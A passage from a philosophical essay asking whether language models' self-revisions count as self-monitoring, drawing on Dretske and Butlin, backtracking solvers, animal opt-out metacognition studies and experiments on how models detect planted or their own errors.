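| | Carries on | Goes back and checks |
|---|---|---|
| In state R | 10% | 50% |
| Not in state R | 70% | 65% |

Going back helps a lot in state R and does slight harm elsewhere, perhaps because the model sometimes abandons a correct answer. Training that rewards correct answers will therefore make the model more likely to write "wait" in state R and less likely to write it otherwise. Training has this effect because R tends to occur when something has gone wrong, so on Dretske's account R acquires the function of indicating trouble, even if nobody at the company knows that R exists. The example shows how training could give a trigger a meaning of its own, though whether real models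 have a state like R that responds to their own mistakes is a separate question.

Butlin thinks the kind of learning matters too, at least for whether a system is an agent. The image classifier AlexNet learned from correctly labelled pictures. It meets Dretske's conditions but doesn't seem to pursue any goal. Butlin therefore also requires that a system learn to produce outputs for the sake of what they lead to later. R1-Zero's revisions seem to fit this requirement well, because writing "wait" earns no reward in itself and helps only if it makes the text that follows more likely to reach the right answer. By contrast, Butlin denies that a system becomes an agent by learning to copy an agent's behaviour, which would exclude models that only imitate the traces of search programs. R1 is a mixed case, since it trained on examples of reasoning as well as on rewards.

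A state can be correlated with several things at once, which is a difficulty for Dretske. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and in their habitat this takes them down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. We could say that the magnets' function is to indicate north or that it is to indicate low oxygen. State R is just as ambiguous. Its function might be to indicate an error, but errors are more common on hard problems and after odd-looking numbers, so it might be to indicate one of those instead. If R indicates only that the problem is hard, it gives the model no information about its own work.

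Dretske answered that the creature must be able to learn any number of new ways of detecting the same thing. A model that could only detect odd-looking numbers would fail this requirement. A model that learned to enter state R after odd-looking numbers, then after contradictions, then after failed checks, would more plausibly be detecting errors, because these cues are all signs of error.

### What reward training adds to revision

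In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) investigated where revisions come from. They gave the same reward training on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown to two small models of about the same size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. The models started with similar, low accuracy. After about 30 of the 250 training steps, Qwen began to write much longer answers and solve more puzzles. It ended at about 60% correct, while Llama reached only about 30%.

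The researchers suspected that Qwen already had useful habits that the training could strengthen. They used another language model to count four of them in the models' text: checking results, abandoning a failing approach, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Before any reward training, Qwen did all four more often than Llama. Reward training can only strengthen behaviour that already turns up in some successful attempts, so a model that never goes back can't learn from rewards when to do so.

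To test the idea, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on a small set of worked examples that showed these habits, which they call priming. After the same reward training as before, Llama now matched or exceeded Qwen. They also tried several variations:

- Priming with empty reasoning, or with meaningless filler of the same length, left Llama at about 30–35%. So a longer answer was not enough.
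- Priming with examples that all ended in wrong answers worked as well as priming with correct ones.
- When the examples showed all four habits, reward training strengthened checking and going back, while the other two faded.

The wrong-answer result fits Dretske's account. Llama could learn backtracking from examples in which it had never led to a correct answer. Later reward training preserved the habit because backtracking now led to reward.

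However, the experiment doesn't show that Llama learned *when* to go back. Trying more combinations gives a model more chances to find the right one, so a model that went back at random moments might also have improved. None of the controls rules this out. Researchers could test it by priming a model with examples that go back at random points and checking whether reward training moves the revisions to more useful places.

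Even if a model learns when to revise, what it learns may have little to do with the model itself. Qwen typically wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", which compares a number with the target, much as the four-queens program compares the positions of two queens. Later in training, Qwen dropped such remarks and tried one solution after another until it found one that worked. Reward training made it better at the puzzle but also made it look more like an ordinary search program.

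Two other papers from 2025 help separate what reasoning training adds from what a model could already do. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Jake Ward and colleagues studied a version of Llama that DeepSeek-AI had trained on R1's output. They found a pattern of internal activity in the original Llama that made the reasoning version backtrack more often when they added it there, but had no such effect when they added it to the original. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Constantin Venhoff and colleagues switched on reasoning behaviours in ordinary models at the right moments. This closed up to 91% of the gap in mathematics scores between those models and reasoning models, while intervening on only 12% of tokens.

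These findings resemble the case of the bird, whose visual system could already pick out red pellets before it learned to peck at them. Ordinary training seems to have given Llama an internal pattern, and reasoning training connected that pattern to a new behaviour. But Ward's reasoning model learned by imitating R1, not from rewards, so it lacks the kind of learning history that Butlin asks for. The results also don't show what the pattern represented in the original Llama. It might have tracked errors, or helped Llama predict when a human author was about to reconsider.

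### A backtracking solver with a learned trigger

If learning when to revise makes the difference, a backtracking program that has learned when to revise should count as monitoring itself. Such programs have existed since at least 2001, when Horvitz, Ruan and colleagues taught a program to predict whether a solver's search would take a long time (*A Bayesian Approach to Tackling Hard Computational Problems*).

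The puzzles were Latin squares, grids where each symbol appears exactly once in every row and column, like a sudoku without the smaller boxes. Each had 34 rows and 34 columns, with 380 cells left blank. The solver made some of its choices at random, so it could solve the same puzzle quickly on one run and very slowly on the next.

For their best-known result, Horvitz and colleagues ran the solver 5,000 times on a single puzzle, using 4,000 runs for training and 1,000 for testing. They tracked 18 quantities over the first 1,000 choice points, which are the places where the solver picks a value without being forced to. Summarising how each quantity changed gave 135 variables. A learning program then built a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests, to predict whether a run would be longer or shorter than the median.

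The tree used only four of the basic quantities:

- how evenly the blank cells were spread over the rows and columns
- how many blank cells were left, on average, in each row or column
- how deep the shallowest branch of the search went
- how often the average depth of the search switched between rising and falling

Some of these predictors make sense. Puzzles with evenly spread blanks are harder, for instance, and few blanks mean the solver has nearly finished. But the learning program also found that frequent changes in average depth predicted a short run, and Horvitz and colleagues had no intuitive explanation for this.

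The table shows how often the predictions were right. The baseline knows only how run times were distributed in training.

| Solver and puzzles | Learned tree | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Latin-square solver, one puzzle many times | 96.3% | 48.9% |
| The same, average of ten more puzzles, each with its own tree | 81.2% | 49.7% |
| Latin-square solver, a new puzzle on each run | 71.5% | 53.9% |
| General logic solver, one puzzle many times | 60.3% | 51.7% |
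| General logic solver, a new puzzle on each run | 71.5% | 52.6% |

The results on the ten further puzzles show that the 96.3% was unusually good. The general logic solver did worse on a single puzzle, probably because it recorded few facts specific to Latin squares.

The rows with a single puzzle matter most here. A tree might succeed on changing puzzles by detecting which ones are hard, but difficulty can't explain why one run on the same puzzle is longer than another. The tree must be using information about how that particular search is going, which is a clearer example of a signal about the system's own processing than most revisions in a reasoning model.

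Horvitz and colleagues proposed using the prediction to decide when to restart. The solver runs for $O$ steps. If it hasn't finished, the tree predicts whether it will finish within $L$ steps in total. If the prediction is no, the solver restarts at once, and otherwise it carries on to step $L$ before giving up. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the prediction, and let $P_O$ and $P_L$ be the chances that a run finishes within $O$ and $L$ steps. The expected number of runs is

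$$E(N) = \frac{1}{A(P_L - P_O) + P_O}$$

and the average length of a run is at most

$$O + (L - O)\big[A P_L + (1 - A)(1 - P_L)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the probability that the solver continues past step $O$, either because the tree correctly predicts success or because it fails to predict failure. Multiplying the two expressions gives an upper limit on the expected total.

Suppose that no run finishes within 1,000 steps and one in five finishes within 10,000. Without predictions, the solver needs five runs on average, or up to 50,000 steps. That limit falls to about 41,300 steps with a tree that is right 60% of the time, and to about 16,200 with one that is right 95% of the time. For the actual puzzle, Horvitz and colleagues calculated that the solver would need 27,000 steps with the most accurate tree, compared with 38,000 for the best possible fixed schedule.

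This trigger meets Dretske's conditions about as well as anything in a reasoning model does. Certain patterns in the search correlate with long runs, the program learned to predict a long run when they occur, and it learned this because of the correlation. Butlin holds that a system keeps its status after its training has stopped, so by that standard it doesn't matter that the tree was learned beforehand and stays fixed while the solver is working. R1's weights are also fixed while it answers a question.

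A supporter of Butlin might object instead that the tree learned from labelled examples of short and long runs rather than from rewards. Later solvers remove that difference. In 2018, Jia Hui Liang and colleagues published a restart rule that keeps learning while the solver runs. It predicts the quality of the next learned clause from that of the last three, and restarts the search if the prediction is exceptionally bad. In 2024, Chunxiao Li and colleagues used rewards to teach solvers when to reset, which means restarting and scrambling the scores that determine which variable to try next. The solver tries both resetting and not resetting, and shifts toward whichever has earned more reward.

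AI agents now write solvers as well. In 2025, Cunxi Yu and colleagues at NVIDIA described SATLUTION, a system in which language-model agents repeatedly rewrite the code of a whole solver and keep the versions that do better. The agents started from solvers in the 2024 round of an annual competition, and their versions outperformed the human-designed winners of the 2025 round. If the agents change a restart rule and keep the change because it helps, no person has given that rule its purpose. Yet the rule is still a few lines of ordinary code, and a person could easily have written the same lines.

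Someone who thinks learned triggers make R1 self-monitoring can accept that the solvers monitor themselves too, but then learning no longer distinguishes reasoning models from search programs.

### Why animal researchers distrust rewarded responses

Psychologists who study animals have argued about learned triggers for decades and have mostly reached the opposite conclusion from the one in the debate about AI. If an animal could have learned a response through rewards, they see that as a reason not to call the response metacognitive.

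The argument concerns opt-out tests. In *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?*, Watson (2024) describes the two signs of metacognition researchers look for. The animal should decline mainly the difficult questions, and it should do worse when it cannot decline. The second sign matters because an animal that declines the right questions should do better on the ones it accepts.

*Formal models in animal-metacognition research* (Smith, Zakrzewski and Church, 2015) describes one such test with a macaque. The monkey saw a box of bright dots at one of 60 densities and had to classify the 30 lowest densities as sparse and the 30 highest as dense. A correct answer earned food and a wrong one brought a delay. The monkey could also skip to the next box, with no reward or penalty. Over about 3,000 trials, it mostly skipped boxes near the border between sparse and dense, where it was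 most likely to make mistakes. People often behave the same way, and they say they skip when they feel uncertain.

But the monkey may not have needed to monitor anything. On the associative explanation, it learned only how rewarding each response had been at each density. Near the border, both "sparse" and "dense" had often led to a delay, so both became unattractive. Skipping was equally attractive at every density, so the monkey preferred it near the border. Smith and colleagues built a model of this kind with only two adjustable numbers. It reproduced the monkey's 180 response rates (three responses at each of 60 densities) with an average error of less than two percentage points.

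They don't think this settles the matter. One can also build a model in which the monkey monitors its confidence and skips any box whose density seems to fall between two limits, say 24 and 36. That model also needs only two adjustable numbers, so the associative model isn't simpler by that measure.

Researchers became especially wary of tests that gave the animal food for opting out. *The comparative study of metacognition* (2008) calls this practice an "interpretative danger", because the reward could make opting out attractive whether or not the animal was uncertain. R1's revisions look suspect by that standard. Training rewarded attempts that contained useful revisions, so R1 could have learned to revise in response to some feature of the text without any self-monitoring.

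The two attitudes to learning are easier to reconcile than they seem, because Dretske was asking whether an internal state represents anything, whereas the animal researchers are asking what it represents. Learning can give a trigger a meaning that isn't about the learner. If the monkey learned to avoid boxes of medium density, for example, it may well have a learned indicator in Dretske's sense, but that indicator represents the density of the box.

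### Transfer tests for monkeys and models

Animal researchers responded to the associative explanation by changing the tests. They stopped rewarding the opt-out response and used memory tasks, where nothing on the screen shows how difficult the question is. They also held back the results until the end of a block of trials, so that an animal couldn't easily connect a reward or penalty with the response that earned it.

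Transfer tests go further by changing the task. A habit of declining one kind of stimulus should then be useless, but an animal that has learned to decline when it is uncertain should manage the new task straight away. In *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, both monkeys and people carried the response over to new tasks and still declined the hardest trials, even though feedback came only at the end of each block. Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, replied that simple learning from rewards could explain even this.

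Another experiment, *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, used monkeys that had already learned to decline difficult questions about the length of an arc. To take part, they had to decline the hardest questions at least 30 percentage points more often than the easiest. The researchers then gave the monkeys the same option in a different task, where they had to remember which of two pictures had appeared first. The monkeys could judge how well they remembered the order.

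Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, report a consensus that simple associative learning can't fully explain results like these in great apes and some macaques. They also describe a monkey that kept using the opt-out response properly when magnetic pulses to its brain disrupted its memory, a change it couldn't have detected from the picture on the screen.

A transfer test for language models would have to deal with the fact that they have read about almost everything. A model may decline a question about medieval tax law because people often call such questions difficult, and it could do this in a field where it had never earned any reward. The test therefore needs questions whose difficulty depends on the model and can't be read off the wording. One way to do this would be as follows:

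1. Make two copies of a model and teach each one a different set of invented facts.
2. Using only arithmetic problems, reward both copies for declining when they would otherwise get the answer wrong.
3. Stop all training, then ask both copies about both sets of facts, with no feedback.
4. Check whether each copy declines the questions that only the other can answer.

Both copies get the same questions, so neither can work out from the wording alone which ones to decline. A similar test for revision would let the model answer and then give it the option to revise. Researchers could also imitate the magnetic pulses by adding noise to the model's internal activity while leaving the text unchanged. If the model revised more often when the noise had caused errors, and did so in tasks where it had never been trained to revise, then whatever triggers its revisions would probably be responding to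 something in its own processing.

*Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, a 2026 study, has already adapted the opt-out idea for language models. It used general-knowledge questions with two options, four options or none, and compared how confidence and accuracy varied in models and people. This is a useful start, but a question with two options is easier to guess than one with none, so a model could adjust its confidence to the format without monitoring its own knowledge. The study also measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. This is a better guide, though it can also depend on features of the question.

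Surprisingly, the learned trigger in these search programs hardly transfers to new problems, while the one a programmer wrote transfers widely. Horvitz and colleagues had to build a new tree for each of their ten additional puzzles, and a tree that measures how evenly the blanks are spread would be useless for checking a computer chip. Glucose's fixed restart rule works on any problem that someone can write as clauses. If transfer is the better evidence, learning the trigger is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-monitoring.

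### Copying a learned trigger into fixed code

We can also test whether learning matters by removing it and keeping everything else the same. Horvitz and colleagues' best tree is small enough for a programmer to copy by hand into a few lines of code. Suppose one solver uses the original tree and another uses the copy. Given the same puzzle and the same random choices, they will restart at the same moments for the same reasons. If learning is what makes a trigger count as self-monitoring, only the first solver monitors itself, although nobody could tell the two apart by watching them work.

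A defender of learning could say that the copy inherits its function from the original. This seems right, and the defender probably needs it to be right, because DeepSeek-AI released R1's weights and people now run copies of the model that never went through training themselves. It would be absurd to say that only the original monitors itself.

But if copies inherit their function, it is hard to exclude rules that people write. The programmer copied the tree because it worked. Solver designers also test their own ideas on hundreds of benchmark problems and keep what works. A rule that survives is there partly because of its good effects, just as a learned trigger is. The main difference is that the feedback passes through a person.

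Alternatively, the defender can insist that history matters and accept the consequences. If another programmer wrote the same lines of code as a guess and never tested them, the defender would have to say that this second program doesn't monitor itself. Butlin accepts a similar result for agency. He thinks a perfect replica of an adult human that emerged from a swamp by chance wouldn't immediately be an agent, because it would have no history of learning.

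This is a consistent view about where functions come from, but it doesn't fit the question about self-monitoring very well. That question is whether a system keeps track of its own work and uses what it finds. A solver using the lucky guess would detect a search that was going badly as often as one using the learned tree, and would save as much time. It would be strange to say that it only *acts as if* it kept track, since it does everything the self-monitoring solver with the learned tree does.

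Learning does matter when we try to find out what a trigger responds to. We can read a programmer's rule and see what it measures. A learned trigger may depend on something nobody thought of, as the changes in average depth showed. This could be a fact about the system's own processing or a superficial feature of the problem. R1 learned its trigger, which is a good reason to look inside the model, but we can't infer from this what the trigger depends on.

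### An error signal that nobody had to learn

The claim that self-monitoring requires learning also has an awkward consequence for people. One-year-olds already show the brain's error signal, but they have learned a great deal by that age, so the signal may not be innate. If it were innate, genes would build the circuit, and it would work the first time a baby reached for the wrong thing. But if only learned triggers count, the baby's brain would not be monitoring itself, however accurate the signal was and however well the baby used it.

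Dretske faced a more general version of this problem. In 1986 he proposed that a creature can represent something definite only if it can learn. Critics objected that people and animals seem to have innate perceptual systems, and that these can certainly get things wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in 1988 he dropped the requirement for representation in general and kept it only for the kind of content that explains behaviour. Daniel Dennett asked why learning should be needed even there, when evolution or design could set up the same connection between a state of the world, an internal state and an action. Butlin replies that without the requirement, thermostats and some plants would count as agents, though he grants that a full defence would need more.

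Innate self-monitoring is a coherent idea, whatever one thinks about agency. Watson's computer simulation of evolution includes it. Each simulated animal makes 100 decisions in its life. In each, it can opt out and receive 1 unit of food, or attempt a task and receive a larger amount $R$ if it succeeds. It inherits a trait $M$, between 0 and 1, that determines how accurately it can judge its chance of success. If its true chance is $P$, its estimate comes from a normal distribution with mean $P$ and standard deviation $1 - M$. A higher $M$ uses more energy. The animals never learn, but those that eat more have more offspring, who inherit their traits with small random changes.

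Accurate judgement can be worthwhile despite its drawbacks when the chance of success varies. Suppose that success brings 4 units, opting out brings 1, and an animal that always attempts the task succeeds a quarter of the time. If its chance is always one in four, attempting the task also brings an average of 1 unit, so good judgement gains nothing. But if its chance is one in two half of the time and zero the other half, an animal that can tell the difference will attempt the task only when it has a chance, and will average 1.5 units per decision. In Watson's simulations, accurate judgement evolved when the chance of success varied a lot, and most strongly when the task was difficult but the reward was high.

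The simulation doesn't show that any real animal is born with such an ability. Watson also points out that it would probably give the same results if the animals were estimating the size of the reward instead of their own chances, which would be less clearly metacognition. Even so, an animal that inherited an accurate sense of when it was likely to fail, and used it to decide what to attempt, would be monitoring itself by any ordinary standard. If psychologists found that newborn babies could do this, they would say that babies are born able to monitor themselves, even though the babies hadn't learned to do it.

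## Does detecting one's own mistakes make the difference?

The error signal in a baby's brain follows the baby's own wrong choice. The four-queens program made no mistakes, so it had none to detect. But in the invented trace about two numbers, the model corrects its own product from 902 to 912. If reasoning models can detect their own mistakes and search programs can't, then revision is not the same kind of process as retreat, and the third premise of the argument from search programs is false.

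### Bad guesses and bad reasoning

A dead end means that a guess failed, which can happen without any mistake in the system's reasoning. To act on a mistake, the system has to treat its earlier work as possibly wrong, and search programs don't do this. When the four-queens program backtracks from row 3, it relies on its test having been right about every column.

Suppose the programmer forgot about diagonals, so that the test compares only columns. The run is now very short:

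```
1
1 2
1 2 3
1 2 3 4     reported as a solution
```

All four queens stand on the same diagonal. The program never backtracks, reports success and cannot detect the error.

A subtler bug would be to leave out the vertical bars in $|r_1 - r_2| = |c_1 - c_2|$, which makes the test miss every diagonal that runs down to the left. The program then puts several queens on attacked squares during the search, but the first complete board it accepts happens to be 2 4 1 3, which is correct. So a right answer doesn't show that the steps that produced it were sound.

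A person looking at the board 1 2 3 4 would probably see the problem at once. A model that writes "I added wrongly" seems to notice a problem in its own work in the same way. This apparent error detection is a better reason than flexibility or learning to credit models with self-monitoring, because a mistake directly concerns the quality of the model's own processing.

But the wrong product was also in the text available to the model. When the model writes "wait, that is wrong", it may have tracked how reliable its own work was, or it may only have found two inconsistent statements in the text.

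### What counts of revision leave out

Researchers often measure how much a model corrects itself by counting its revisions, which they usually call backtracking. They tend to have another language model do the counting, using a written rubric. Three rubrics from 2026 differ on what to count.

*CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) counts admissions of error such as "I made a mistake", but it also counts giving up an approach because it doesn't work. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) shares several authors with that paper but uses a much stricter rubric, which requires the model to be correcting itself. Rejecting a candidate on the evidence doesn't count, because "the model was not mistaken". *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) uses a different rubric for each subject. For mathematics,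 it counts a new approach after a failed attempt but excludes minor arithmetic corrections. For graduate-level science, it counts corrections to signs and formulas.

The table applies the rubrics to the two revisions in the invented trace.

| Rubric | Drops the assumption that both numbers are even | Replaces 902 with 912 |
|---|---|---|
| *CEDAR-GRPO* | Counts | Counts |
| *AbductionBench* | Doesn't count | Counts |
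| Roytburg and colleagues, mathematics | Counts | Probably doesn't count |

The last two would each report one case of backtracking in this trace, but not the same one.

*CEDAR-GRPO* applied reward training to a small model derived from R1, using tasks that mostly involve finding or judging explanations. The rubric's average count rose from 0.69 to 0.93 per trace, and to 1.09 when the training also rewarded good use of the evidence. The paper interprets this as a sign that some error correction emerges from reward training. But a model that considered more explanations and dropped more of them would also score higher on this rubric, even if it never caught a mistake of its own.

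The stricter count in *AbductionBench* comes closer to measuring whether models detect their own mistakes, and its results are less favorable. Around the middle of the reasoning, models corrected themselves more often in failed attempts than in successful ones. Difficult problems may cause both the corrections and the wrong answers, so this doesn't show that self-correction is harmful. The rubric also counts contradictions that the model never acknowledges, and these were more common in failed attempts from the first steps.

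One recent model, GPT-5.6-Luna, corrected itself in only one of 684 traces. The low count may reflect the traces more than the model. Roytburg and colleagues left the leading proprietary models out of their study because the companies provide only summaries of the reasoning, and a summary may well omit a mistake and its correction. Backtracking is difficult to count even in full traces. Their automated judge agreed fairly well with people on whether a trace contained any backtracking, but poorly on how much.

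### Planted errors

Another approach is to put a mistake into a model's reasoning and see whether the model recovers. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, did this with seven models:

1. The model writes the first 100 tokens of a solution.
2. A different model, Llama 3.1 405B, inserts an error, for example by moving a decimal point or changing multiplication to division.
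3. The first model continues from the altered text as if it had written all of it.
4. Llama 3.1 405B checks whether the final answer is correct.

In another version, a different model wrote the opening as well. The table shows the share of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, for five of the models. QwQ and R1 are the reasoning models.

| Model | No planted error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
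|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

R1 recovered from nearly every error, but this doesn't quite show that it's good at detecting its own mistakes in particular. It did almost as well when another model had written the opening, so its success doesn't depend on special access to its own work. QwQ did much better with its own opening, but Silver and colleagues attribute this to style. QwQ seems to start checking its work only when the text so far reads like its own.

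The grading also covered only final answers. R1 habitually goes back over a problem, so it could recover from an error by working everything out again, without noticing the error. When a model did notice an error, it was often visible in the text. In one example, Llama 3.3 continues from a line that gives an overtime rate of 1.5 times normal pay, then writes that the problem gives 1.2.

Planted errors may also be unusually easy to catch, as Silver and colleagues acknowledge. An inserted "15" where the model predicted "1.5" will stand out as an unlikely token. The model's own mistakes usually don't stand out, because it assigned them a high probability when it generated them. In any case, the planted errors come from Llama 3.1 405B, not from the model that has to deal with them.

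### The same error from a model and from a user

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) compared how models treat the same error in their own text and in a user's message, with everything else held constant. A model that tracked its own reliability should be better at catching errors in its own text. But the 14 models Tsui tested, none of them reasoning models, often corrected the user's error and missed the same error when it appeared to be theirs. Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot and puts it at 64.5%. Tsui planted the errors in this comparison, but the models also missed mistakes they had made unprompted, and they caught some of these when Tsui presented them as coming from outside.

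Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples, which rarely show anyone making a mistake and then correcting it. Further training on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. Adding the word "Wait" to the model's text, without further training, reduced it by 89.3%.

In that last result, the experimenter supplied the word "wait", and the model detected the mistake afterwards. The word in R1's traces therefore need not mean that the model had already detected a mistake. A model that wrote "wait" every few sentences out of habit would catch more errors than one that never did, even if it had detected nothing beforehand. Reward training could strengthen such a habit because it increases reward.

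Tsui also found a pattern of internal activity that reflects whose turn it is in the conversation. Changing this pattern changed whether the models corrected errors. So these models, unlike Glucose, have a way of marking some material as their own, though it is crude. The pattern depends on position in the conversation, and the models treated Tsui's planted errors as theirs because of where they appeared. It also made the models less critical of their own work, whereas self-monitoring is supposed to make them more critical.

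### Confidence at the moment of a mistake

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, looked at mistakes as models made them. Four small models solved mathematics problems step by step. After each step, they gave percentages for their confidence in that step and their confidence that the whole solution was still on track. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first faulty step in each attempt, without seeing the percentages. Its answers matched a hand check on 28 of 30 attempts.

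Theron used only problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. The study mainly compared the first mistake in a failed attempt with the same step in a sound attempt at the same problem by the same model. The problem is therefore equally hard in both attempts, and only the quality of the work differs.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average on-track confidence at the first mistake | 95.1% | 97.2% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
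| Mistakes where confidence fell by 10 points or more | 1.6% | 8.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Matching sound steps where it did so | 1.4% | 4.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Correct answer after a mistake with a 95% tag | 21.2% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| Correct answer after a mistake with a 10% tag | 27.5% | 20.8% | 8.4% | 24.5% |
| Correct answer after a sound step with a 95% tag | 92.6% | 81.8% | 69.7% | 93.8% |
| Correct answer after a sound step with a 10% tag | 89.1% | 68.8% | 62.1% | 75.7% |

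The first three rows show that the models rarely detected their mistakes. Llama's confidence fell about twice as often at mistakes as at sound steps, which may be a weak sign of monitoring, but over 90% of its mistakes came with no such fall.

For the other rows, Theron replaced the model's percentages with invented ones and let it continue. A 10% tag after a mistake made the model more likely to reach the right answer, but after a sound step it made the model more likely to abandon good work. In another version, Theron instructed the model to re-examine earlier steps whenever the on-track percentage was below 50%. With the 10% tag, Llama then backtracked in 92.3% of continuations after a mistake and 91.7% after a sound step. Whether it backtracked had almost nothing to do with whether it had made a mistake, and in Nelson and Narens's terms, the models had control without monitoring.

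This makes false alarms expensive. Let $\pi$ be the share of alarms that are genuine, $\Delta_{\text{err}}$ the gain from raising doubt after a mistake, and $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ the loss from raising it after a sound step. Alarms are worthwhile only if

$$\pi > \frac{\Delta_{\text{clean}}}{\Delta_{\text{err}} + \Delta_{\text{clean}}}$$

For Llama the gain is 10.2 percentage points and the loss is 13.0, so at least 56% of alarms must be genuine for the gains to offset the losses. A search program with a correct test does not have this problem, because every dead end it detects is real.

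Theron measured only the percentages the models wrote. A model might have a useful internal signal that never affects those percentages, as Oh and Gobet suggested about signals of confidence. None of the four was a reasoning model, so R1 or its successors might do better.

### Tests that don't rely on self-report

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tried to detect such signals from models' choices, as the opt-out tests do with animals. In the Delegate Game, a model tries to get as many correct answers as possible for its team. It can answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate whose earlier performance it has seen. Ackerman had already tested the models on the same questions, so knew which ones each model was likely to get wrong.

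The models could do well by passing on questions that look difficult to anyone. Ackerman therefore removed the effects of topic, question length, human difficulty ratings and similar features, and measured how closely the remaining variation in the choices matched the earlier results. The best score across 17 models and four sets of questions was 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match.

For some models, Ackerman could also see the probabilities they had given each option in the earlier test, and check whether they kept the questions on which those probabilities had strongly favoured one option. The best score was nearly 0.5, even after allowing for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Newer models generally did better, and seem to have some information about their own chances of answering correctly, but they make limited use of it.

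The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the earlier test, learns that its previous answer was wrong and has to give a different one. Its previous answer is not shown. Since models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, Ackerman also ran a version in which the previous answer had merely been "lost in transmission". If a model changes its answer in $G$% of cases in the game and $N$% in the neutral version, its score is

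$$\frac{G - N}{100 - N}$$

With invented figures of 44% and 30%, the score would be 14/70, or 20%. Some recent models had modest success, and none of the alternative explanations that Ackerman tested could account for the results of OpenAI's GPT models.

The answer the model has to avoid isn't in the text, so the model can't pass this test by finding an inconsistency there. It needs some access to what it would otherwise say. Passing is therefore good evidence that a model can track something about its own processing, but not that it detects its own mistakes, because the experimenter tells it that the answer was wrong.

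### Perner's challenge

Another problem with the Delegate Game is that a model might pass on a question because it judges the question hard, without representing itself as uncertain. The psychologist Josef Perner raised this objection to animal opt-out tests in 2012, and Langland-Hassan calls it Perner's challenge. Whether a room feels hot depends on the person in it, but "this room is hot" is still a statement about the room. Similarly, how hard a question seems depends on who is answering, but "this question is hard" is still a statement about the question, not about the answerer's uncertainty.

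Transfer tests don't avoid this problem. An animal that can tell when a task is hard can decline hard questions in a new task as well as in an old one. In Proust's model, one process weighs the evidence for each answer and a second adjusts how much confidence the animal needs before it responds. Langland-Hassan points out that we could equally describe the second process as setting how difficult a question may be before the animal declines it.

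In reply, he accepts that opt-out tests may measure only judgements of difficulty, but argues that such judgements matter for self-knowledge anyway. He starts from the philosopher Gareth Evans's idea that you can find out whether you believe it's raining by considering whether it's raining, without looking inside yourself. If you conclude that it is, you can safely say that you believe it.

It's harder to see how this could tell you that you have no opinion. No fact about the weather in San Francisco shows that you don't know what the weather is like there. Langland-Hassan suggests that people can learn a rule that takes them from finding a question very difficult to believing that they don't know the answer. The animals in opt-out tests may have the ability that this rule depends on, even if they never go on to form a belief about themselves.

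Proust considers this kind of self-knowledge shallow. Langland-Hassan asks in reply whether self-awareness gets much deeper, and notes that nobody seems to have a non-verbal test for a deeper kind.

Language models could easily learn the rule, since people apply it in writing all the time. But Langland-Hassan adds the condition that the person must judge the difficulty by trying to answer the question, not by some more objective standard. A model that says "I don't know" because most people wouldn't know has followed the rule without meeting this condition. Ackerman tried to separate following the rule from meeting the condition by adjusting for what college-educated people would know.

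A similar rule would cover mistakes: if a line you wrote is wrong, believe that you made a mistake. Following this rule requires a reliable way to tell which lines are yours. A model that followed it in the planted-error experiments would have attributed somebody else's error to itself.

### Keeping the task fixed and varying the system

To answer Perner, we need a case in which the task stays the same while the system becomes less reliable. Theron's comparison of good and bad attempts comes close, but it leaves the mistakes to chance. An experimenter could cause them instead, using the fact that a language model stores the results of its internal computation for each earlier token, so that it doesn't have to recompute them:

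1. A model works through multiplication problems in writing, while the experimenters add noise to the internal activity it uses for multiplying. Some of its products come out wrong.
2. The experimenters remove the noise as soon as the model has written a product, so that it's in full working order when it might check.
3. The model continues in two ways from the same text. In one, it keeps its stored results, including the effects of the noise. In the other, it recomputes them from the text alone.
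4. The experimenters compare how often it revises the product.

The problem, the text and the model's weights are the same in both versions. Without the noise, the stored results would be the same too, because the text and the weights determine them. If the model revises wrong products equally often in both versions, it's finding the errors by reading the text. If it revises them more often when it keeps its stored results, something left over from the faulty computation is causing it to check.

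The experimenters would also need trials in which the noise did not change the answer. A model that revised these correct products as often as incorrect ones would be reacting to the noise, much as someone who feels dizzy might check all their work. This would still count as tracking its own state, but not as detecting a mistake.

Finally, the experimenters could ask the model how many other models would get the product right, and let it pass the problem to a teammate. If the noise only makes the problem seem harder, the model's estimate for the others should fall too. If the estimate stays the same but the model passes the problem on more often, Perner's explanation fails, because the model is treating the difficulty as its own.

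### Programs that check their own computation

The simple four-queens program can't detect that its test is faulty, but engineers have for decades been building programs that detect their own faults.

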